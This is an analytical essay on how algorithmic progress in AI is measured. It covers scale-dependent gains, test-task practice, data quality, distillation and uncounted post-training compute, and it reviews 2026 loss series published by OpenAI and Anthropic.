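The 3.7× factor has a different cause. An influential 2020 scaling study recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. If the Chinchilla result is right, a developer following the 2020 advice wastes more compute as runs get larger.

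The paper derives a formula for this waste. The gain from switching to the Chinchilla balance is about 1× at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. The gain grows with scale even though the architecture and data stay the same. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and the researchers say they don't know which rule many models used.

Together, the three factors come to 3,360×, leaving a 6.5× gap to the 22,000× inferred from published models. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360× on a logarithmic scale. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930×, which the November 2026 revision cut by half. The revised paper's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between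 the exponents by 25% in either direction.

The experiments are therefore strong evidence that transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, at least at small scale, but much weaker evidence for any particular gain at 10^22 FLOP. The extrapolation makes scale-dependence a plausible explanation for most of the 22,000×, but the missing gains could also come from better data or innovations that nobody tested.

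### How adjusting for time can overcorrect

When a better method steepens the curve, compute and efficiency interact, so the benefit of improving either one depends on the level of the other.

Suppose developers switch in year 0 from a recipe with slope k of 0.168 to one with a slope of 0.20. The two recipes are equally good at 10^24 FLOP, and methods don't improve afterwards. If compute grows 4.5× a year, the frontier run in year 3 uses 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the score has risen by 0.90 units, compared with 0.76 under the old recipe.

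A researcher who uses the old slope would attribute the difference of 0.14 units to algorithmic progress, or 0.048 units a year for three years, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.3× a year. But a developer who stayed at 10^24 FLOP would have gained nothing. The date adjustment counts part of compute's effect as algorithmic progress, which is the opposite of the error in a pooled fit. After the adjustment, a tenfold increase in compute appears to add 0.39 units, but it actually adds 0.46 with the current recipe.

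A time-indexed regression avoids this error if all its models use the new recipe. Datasets covering many years mix recipes, however, and the slope may change gradually. Let the slope rise by h each year:

S = (k + h × t) × x + b₀ + m × t

Here x is ln(C/C₀), the log of compute relative to a reference amount C₀, and m is the yearly gain from better methods at C₀. A regression that assumes one slope will then estimate roughly

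slope ≈ k + h × (average t)

date coefficient ≈ m + h × (average x)

These approximations hold when the data are spread fairly evenly around their averages. The estimated slope describes a training recipe from the middle of the period, so it understates how much extra compute helps with the newest recipe. The date coefficient measures progress at the dataset's average compute. If C₀ is a typical budget from the start of the period, h × (average x) is the part of that progress that depended on compute growing. Adding the product of date and log compute to the regression would capture the interaction in principle, but date and compute are already hard to separate, and the product is built from both.

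Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the reference method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of developers who keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more and more compute. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary dense transformer stays at 2×, which counts as no progress by that measure.

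Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares total efficiency gains with and without growth in compute. In the paper's first version, efficiency rose 21,400× by 2025 along the historical path of compute, but only 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads these gains over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. If the 155× gain covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 instead, the doubling time at fixed compute is 18 months. In either case, the single switch from LSTMs to transformers provides most of the gain.

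That switch affects only charts that include models from before it. For recent charts, the question is whether changes since 2017 have steepened the curve further. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the modern transformer's advantage over the early-style one would grow by only 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

Mixture of experts could have a larger effect. The paper treats its advantage as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. The gain is 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one study, but 20× at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. By contrast, Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually harms large ones. For recent models, the gains from new methods probably grow with compute, but nobody has measured by how much at the frontier.

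### Do large gains require large experiments?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefits appear in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. The researchers wanted to know whether AI would keep improving if governments restricted access to chips. From published results, they estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts, both classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they reviewed gave gains of at most about 1.7×.

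They also trained small GPT-style models with and without several of these methods. For each method, they compared how many training steps the modified model and an unmodified model of the same size needed to reach a given loss.

| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
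| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

These results only weakly support the classification. The compute-dependent methods improved with size, but their reported gains never reached 1×, and the combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half. The two model sizes are also too close to establish a trend. Two entries seem wrong. The larger models with multi-query attention and sparse attention reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both below the unmodified model's 3.542, so their gains should be at least 1× by the study's definition.

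The choice of methods also limits the test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article about the same research, explains that the team picked methods that appeared repeatedly across model families and that it had the resources to implement. This ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model, so the experiments include neither of the two innovations with the largest estimated gains.

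Multi-query attention was also a poor test case. It is designed to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, and in its original tests it made generation about 12 times faster. Engineers can predict this speedup from the memory saved, but an experiment that measures only training loss cannot detect it.

A more basic objection is that a method can help most in large runs even if researchers can discover it in small ones. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the original transformer models took only 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about four million times as much compute as the larger of these. Mixture of experts and multi-query attention also proved useful in small models first. Sanderson and colleagues accept that compute-dependent methods may often first appear in small experiments.

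The LSTM experiments detected the transformer's steeper curve with runs no larger than about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A laboratory with limited compute could test a new method in the same way, by training it at several small sizes and comparing slopes, although it might misjudge the gain at full scale. Scale-dependence therefore limits how much a small developer can gain from a new method, but it is less clear that it limits who can discover one.

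### Progress at a fixed size since 2019

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public programming contest that began in 2024, provides a longer record of progress at small scale. Contestants try to train a model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The main track uses a fixed dataset and allows about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. Every record-setting run comes with its code and training logs.

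*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records to follow up on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach also led. He had AI models estimate each record's training compute from the logs. With data and model size held fixed, the compute required fell roughly 30× in the seven years since GPT-2, or about 1.6× a year. Nearly all the improvement during the contest came from using fewer operations, and only about 1.1× came from performing the same operations faster.

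This rate is very close to the 1.58× a year that he calculates from the earlier paper for runs of 10^18 FLOP, but the two figures cover different innovations. The earlier paper's figure covers 2012 to 2023, and much of it comes from the switch to transformers, which predates GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the earlier paper's experiments give a total gain of 2.85×, or 1.3× a year, while the speedrun rate implies a total of 6.77×. Gundlach suggests that contestants may have tuned their methods too closely to the contest and that the experiments probably missed some innovations.

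The contest's improvements show little sign of depending on scale. They save similar amounts at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly more in the smaller model. Some work only near one model size, and the contest's founder does not expect all of the improvements to carry over to larger models. The result is a reasonable estimate for small models with a fixed architecture type, but it can't measure gains that appear only in much larger runs.

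Allowing the training data to change as well raises the total to around 300×, or 2.2× a year, though Gundlach considers this addition much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Even for the same target model, then, estimates range from 1.6× to 2.5× a year depending on what the experiment holds fixed.

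### Measuring progress more often

Frequent measurement can reduce the error from scale-dependence. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips stays almost constant. Forecasting this scenario requires the rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute, which estimates from a period of growing compute will overstate.

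Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With 2025 methods, the company would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the successor, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3×. To remove the effect of larger runs, the company should train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

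In this example, a year of growth in compute inflates the gain by about a third. Davidson argues that the error is small in practice because AI companies probably measure progress every few months. Each new comparison uses the company's latest methods as its reference. Once that reference includes a scale-dependent method, further growth in its advantage over older methods no longer counts as new progress.

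Davidson's numbers give an estimate of the benefit. Compute grows 3-fold in a year, or about 1.3-fold in three months. If the same scale-dependence applies, four quarterly comparisons would together overstate the year's progress by about 7%, instead of 33% with a single annual comparison. By contrast, a researcher who kept comparing transformers with LSTMs would record efficiency gains every year as long as compute kept growing.

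Frequent comparisons estimate progress at the scale a company has already reached. They don't correct the historical record in the same way, because some of the methods behind that progress might have helped little at the compute budgets of a few years earlier. Davidson is also guessing how companies make these comparisons. Outsiders can't apply his correction because it requires scaling curves for successive generations of methods, and he asks companies to publish the data.

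## Data, distillation, post-training and test preparation as further causes

A date coefficient reflects more than new algorithms. Over the years these fits cover, developers also improved their training data, trained small models on the outputs of larger ones, added reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer, and trained them on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

These changes require different corrections. Compute that the chart leaves out should be added to C, and points that a model gained only by practising the test format should be subtracted from S. The remaining improvement is an efficiency gain, and only that gain should multiply C to give effective compute.

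### Practice at the test task

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on the benchmark's questions, for example by including other multiple-choice questions in the pretraining data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) treat this practice as legitimate, unlike training on leaked test questions, and examine how much of newer models' advantage it explains.

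They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining at around that time. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the log compute at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for models trained after the cutoff and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

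The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The remaining difference between the two groups was about half a point on each benchmark and was not statistically significant. The results were similar for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

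Other experiments support the explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' original advantage. Changing the question format could also create or remove the gap. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by the answer a model rates as the most probable continuation. When the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice, a gap of 11 to 12 points appeared. Scoring MMLU by the most probable continuation reduced its gap to less than a point. Newer models were better at choosing a letter but had little more knowledge. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation because they should have raised scores in both formats.

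Test practice can produce a large apparent efficiency gain. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a rise from 50% to 57.3% on MMLU is equivalent to using about 3.3 times as much compute. The newer models were trained about 11 months later on average, so test practice alone could lead a benchmark study to report an efficiency gain of 3 to 4 times a year.

The distortion is larger near the level of random guessing. Among the older models, MMLU scores started to rise at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After these models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, their scores started to rise at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 23 times less. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model this way takes less than 0.01% of the compute in a 10^22 FLOP pretraining run.

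Holding the training recipe fixed doesn't remove this problem. Every Pythia model scored around chance on MMLU, so a researcher comparing only Pythia models would have found almost no improvement with more training compute. After fine-tuning, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families followed similar curves.

The result has limits. Multiple-choice practice does little to lower loss on Wikipedia text, so it can't explain the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from loss. The 56 models used at most about 10^24 FLOP and predate reasoning models. On two harder benchmarks, a significant advantage also remained after fine-tuning: 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, down from 3.6, and 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, down from 1.6. The practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap was no longer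 significant.

The GSM8K result is also harder to interpret. The standard error is about 3 points, so newer models could still have an advantage of up to 6 points. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach models some mathematics, not only the test format. In that case, the newer models' advantage was a real skill, though older models could acquire it with little extra training.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

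Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 blog post that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed the improvement to a larger dataset, much closer to the tasks people measure. He added that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Laboratories pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites for models to practise in.

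This evidence is suggestive but doesn't give a number. Training on a larger dataset also takes more compute, and spending on data shows only what laboratories expect to gain from it. Millidge acknowledged that his case was "theoretically just vibes" and proposed an experiment that would train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this experiment. The team chose one public training recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data improved efficiency 12×, and switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes improved it 3.7×.

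If those gains were independent, they would combine to about 44×. But changing both gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The team describes the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap substantially, since better data gives a 12× gain with the old recipe but only about 4× with the improved one. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made, as in a Shapley value, attributes about 70% of the combined gain to data on a logarithmic scale.

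Data may matter less at the frontier. The team suggests that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large models need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same text many times. Recipe improvements may matter more for large models, since many were designed to keep large runs stable or fit them into memory. The experiment also left out synthetic data and expert-written data, which are central to Millidge's argument.

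Gundlach considers the effect of data quality smaller, perhaps 2× to 4× between GPT-2 and its recent replications at a fixed dataset size. A replication of the largest GPT-2 matched its HellaSwag score after training on under 30 billion tokens, against a reported 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had trained the original on a small dataset repeated many times, so part of the saving came from avoiding repetition. Gundlach finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

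The answer also depends on how researchers measure capability. In the LessWrong thread *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which discusses Millidge's post, some readers took *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as evidence about the role of data. One of its co-authors replied that the paper measures efficiency by loss and makes no claim about what drives capabilities more broadly. Training on medical or programming data can raise scores in those subjects with little effect on the loss for general text.

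### What "algorithmic progress" covers

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the changes into five groups. He stresses that he has no experience training language models, so his figures are rough guesses informed by other people's work.

| Group | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Architecture, optimiser | Up to about 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer itself |
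| Longer inputs | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but he gives no figure |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | Faster code, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 3× to 20× for a given set-up, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but he gives no figure for training |
| New abilities and training stages | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

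Faster code for the same operations should not affect a chart of FLOP against capability, but it can when outsiders estimate compute from chip time. If they assume chips run at 40% of their peak speed but a developer achieves 50%, the estimate is too low and the model looks 1.25 times as efficient as it is.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program that trains a model matching GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from data. Only the learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and together they would reduce it 40-fold, or about 1.7× a year. But Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account was plausible, so they are not independent evidence for it.

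One commenter objected that Byrnes had overlooked dozens of innovations. The commenter's evidence included the HellaSwag comparison of Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, in which Gopher, the oldest, was the most efficient. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain its lead.

Another commenter argued that the groups cannot be separated cleanly. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are useless without an algorithm that can learn from them, and better algorithms generate better synthetic data. The overlapping gains in the Patel experiment illustrate the same difficulty.

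### Counting the teacher's compute

A distilled "student" model can learn from the probabilities that its larger "teacher" assigns to each possible token, or from text the teacher generates. In both cases, charts usually show only the student's own training compute.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues gave an early example of distillation in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). They trained a 66-million-parameter student from BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model. The student scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, or 97% of its teacher's 79.5. Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or about 720 chip-hours.

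Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, but Sanh and colleagues give no compute figure for BERT. They compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT, which needed 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours are 2.9% of that, so the 3% figure probably comes from this comparison. DistilBERT's training compute was more than 3% of BERT's.

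The 3% figure still works as an illustration of the accounting. Suppose that a student needs a fraction s of the teacher's compute and that n students share the teacher's cost equally. If the student is treated as matching the teacher,

efficiency gain = 1 / (s + 1/n)

A chart that leaves out the teacher's compute shows a gain of 1/0.03, or 33×. Counting all of that compute toward one student gives 1/1.03, or 0.97×, so there is no gain. If the teacher's compute is split evenly among ten students, the gain is 7.7×, and among a hundred it is 25×.

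The right figure depends on the question. A developer who can already use the teacher needs only the student's compute, so the 33× figure applies to that developer. But the teacher had to have the capability first, and distillation did not reduce the compute needed to reach it for the first time.

Experiments confirm that DistilBERT relied heavily on its teacher, BERT. Without the training signal from BERT's probabilities, its score fell by about 3 points, more than the gap between the two models. It also started from a copy of half of BERT's layers, and starting from random values instead lowered the score by 3.7 points. The 97% figure also makes DistilBERT look closer to BERT than it was, since ELMo, an older model, scored 68.7, or 86% of BERT's score. DistilBERT kept only about 77% of BERT's improvement over ELMo. An ordinary model might have reached DistilBERT's score with less compute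 than BERT used, in which case even 33× would overstate the gain.

Recent reasoning models can make the omission much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student model on that much text would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating the text would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP more, or several times that if the developer discarded many answers. Training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, thousands of times more than both steps combined.

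The benefit of distillation varies widely between tests. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5 models reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but only 29% on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, while R1 scored 97% and 80%. Epoch AI tentatively expects distillation to reduce the compute needed for capabilities in general several-fold.

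Distillation can keep producing apparent efficiency gains after everyone has adopted it. Byrnes argues that it is the main reason the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. He says a student model of fixed size improves whenever its teacher model does, in answer to a commenter who argued that adopting distillation should give a single improvement. If he is right, the catch-up rate depends partly on continued spending on larger models and would fall if that spending stopped.

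### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Compute that researchers leave out of a training total also looks like efficiency. Let P be pretraining compute and R post-training compute. If a chart records only P, it overstates the model's efficiency by a factor of

(P + R) / P = 1 + R/P

The error is negligible when R is 1% of P, but when R equals P, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. If R grew from almost nothing to equal P in a year when methods actually became 3 times more efficient, the measured gain would be 6×. With a k of 0.168, the missing compute would add about 0.12 units to that year's apparent algorithmic progress, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.297 units a year at the frontier.

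Leaving out post-training compute overstates efficiency gains, and the error is difficult to correct because, according to Epoch AI, public data on post-training compute is too thin to establish a trend. Epoch AI also cites a rough estimate that early reasoning models gained about 10× in efficiency on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. If an estimate like this left out reinforcement learning that used as much compute as pretraining, the true gain would be 5×. Measuring progress by loss instead of benchmark scores avoids the effect of test preparation but misses the gains from post-training.

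Adding R to P may not be enough, because models learn different things from the two kinds of compute. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information each can provide. In pretraining, the model gets up to 16 bits from seeing each next token at first, and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may write 10,000 tokens to receive at most one bit. This is about 30,000 times less information per token than in most of pretraining, or about 3 million times less if each attempt takes a million tokens.

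These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Partial credit can provide more information, and learning whether a solution worked may be more useful than learning the exact wording of an internet comment. Oxford AIGI suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow improvements, while pretraining improves many skills at once. If so, a fit would need separate slopes for P and R instead of one slope for total compute. The slope for R would also depend on whether the benchmarks cover the tasks that laboratories chose for training.

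Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. An answer ten times as long takes at least ten times as much compute to generate, none of which is included in the training total. The gap between gpt-oss-20b's lowest and highest official MMLU scores comes only from longer reasoning. Using Mertens and colleagues' slope, that gap is equivalent to about 3 times more training compute.

Scher, of MIRI, counts reasoning training as algorithmic progress and compares it to the adoption of the transformer, but he accepts that the extra cost of running reasoning models may make some comparisons unfair. Researchers can avoid this by giving every model the same token budget, or by plotting scores against both training compute and the cost of each answer.

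### Matching the correction to the cause

The table lists the main causes. Several can affect the same model, so a study may need more than one control.

| Cause | Effect on the apparent compute–capability relation | Real progress? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Move the curve left and may steepen it | Yes | Train old and new recipes on the same data |
| Better training data | Moves the curve left, mainly for tasks the data covers | Yes, but sometimes narrow | Train one recipe on old and new data |
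| Distillation and synthetic data from a stronger model | Make the student look far more efficient | Yes for developers with access to a teacher | Add a share of the teacher's compute, or exclude these models |
| Uncounted post-training compute | Places recent models too far left | No | Count every stage and fit separate slopes |
| Longer reasoning | Raises scores at the same training compute | Partly, since it adds cost at each use | Fix the token budget |
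| Practice at the test task | Raises scores, especially near chance | Partly, if the skill is useful beyond the test | Fine-tune every model on the same task data |
| Leaked test questions | Raise scores on the affected benchmark | No | Use new or private questions |

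## What the laboratories' own records from 2026 show

Most of these controls need figures that only developers have. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their internal figures, including a few for unreleased models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss series on 22 November. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own series, a set of capability scores and a statement about training compute.

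The figures are first-hand, but each company chose what to publish. Pachocki says that OpenAI hesitated to publish its series because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Both posts are part of a debate about whether laboratories should limit pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, Anthropic had been calling for a lower legal compute threshold since June. News that frontier models need less compute than people think helps Anthropic's case for that change.

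Companies also withhold a great deal of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

### Anthropic's statement about compute

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, so much that total training compute is a far worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. He and Sam McCandlish both disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

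The bound includes post-training, but the largest released models may exceed it. It also does not cover three internal models that appear on Anthropic's charts for August, September and November 2026. Because the bound applies to a single training run, it leaves out the experiments that produced the recipe, and it may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a larger teacher model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

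The share of progress that comes from algorithms depends partly on how fast a company scales up compute. In the worked example of a steady frontier, better methods supply 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or 54%. If compute only doubled each year and methods improved as fast as in the example, methods would supply 72%. A company that kept most of its runs below 10^26 FLOP would therefore get most of its progress from algorithms, even if its researchers were no more inventive than before. Kaplan's remark is also a judgement about Anthropic's own models, and "algorithmic progress" can include better data and reinforcement learning.

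McCandlish's remark that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's compute matters more for anyone fitting a curve. In the worked example, true frontier compute rises from 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. Suppose outsiders estimate the first model's compute correctly, but their error grows until their estimate for the last model is three times too high.

| | True compute | Estimated compute |
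|---|---|---|
| Training run in year 3 | 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Growth in compute per year | 4.5× | 6.5× |
| Slope of the pooled line | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Efficiency gain per year, with k fixed at 0.168 | 5.9× | 4.1× |

The pooled slope moves closer to the true 0.168, but only because one error partly cancels another. The estimated efficiency gain becomes too low because the researcher attributes some of the capability gain to compute growth that never happened. Both estimates change because the overestimate of compute grows over time. If every compute estimate had been three times too high from the start, all the points would have shifted right by the same distance, and neither the slope nor the estimated efficiency gain would have changed.

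Correcting an overestimate of a model's training compute can also show that the model is above an older trend line. If a model seems to lie exactly on a pooled line with a slope of 0.37, but its true compute is a third of the estimate, it is really 0.40 units above the line, which is about 16 months of algorithmic progress at the frontier. Some recent Claude models that look ordinary on public charts may therefore be well above trend. Outsiders can't make the correction precisely, because an upper bound for "most" models doesn't give a compute figure for any of them.

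### OpenAI's loss series

The table gives the losses for some of the 13 base models that OpenAI tested on its own code, as reported by 机器之心 and by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
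| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased in Nov 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted a line with one bend to the losses, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. The ratio between the two rates of loss reduction depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

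The earlier rate of 0.022 averages very uneven progress. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved for almost three years. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, and that GPT-4.5 was the one large improvement in between. It attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. A researcher who used loss as the capability score would have found almost no algorithmic progress at OpenAI during those years, followed by a sudden burst.

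### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

One possible explanation is that research sped up, perhaps because AI systems were doing more of it. The timing fits, but the loss series alone is not enough to distinguish this cause from others. OpenAI's expectations also point to a later date. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in his post that an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI-driven research had already caused the 2026 fall, OpenAI would presumably describe that avalanche as under way.

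In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, gw offers another explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described "Spud", a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, so there was time to apply the accumulated research and then scale up on chips the company already had. gw admits that this explanation may be wrong but treats it as the null hypothesis.

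On this account, the 2026 rate overstates the underlying pace and the earlier rate understates it. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in about three years and eight months, or 0.04 a year. That is almost twice the rate before the bend and about a quarter of the rate after it. Anyone who extends the 2026 line assumes that OpenAI could clear another two-year backlog every year.

Anthropic's loss series gives a partial check. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so the levels can't be compared, but Kaplan considers the slopes comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year.

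Anthropic's latest internal model had a loss of 0.225 in November. From Mythos Preview to that model, the loss fell by 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. This exaggerates the speed-up, because the latest model is unreleased, while Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview internally for some time before releasing it. Among the internal models alone, the loss fell even faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is too short to establish a trend. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's speed-up may look clearer partly because its loss had a long plateau in the earlier period, while Anthropic's kept falling.

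This is modest evidence of a backlog. Faster research across the industry should have affected both companies and may explain some of Anthropic's smaller speed-up. But the plateau followed by a steep fall looks specific to OpenAI.

The bend could also be at least partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI concedes it had little held-out data. The blog's author doubts that an artefact explains the shape, but mentions that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries about 5% more of the total loss, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. In that case, unless OpenAI had already corrected for the change, its models improved during 2024 and the plateau is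 partly an artefact.

A tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026, though it would make the earlier slope look too flat and so inflate the ratio between the two slopes. The choice of test text may matter more for the fall. Loss on code from one company's repository measures how well models predict code, and a shift in the training data towards programming would lower that loss more than it lowered loss on text in general.

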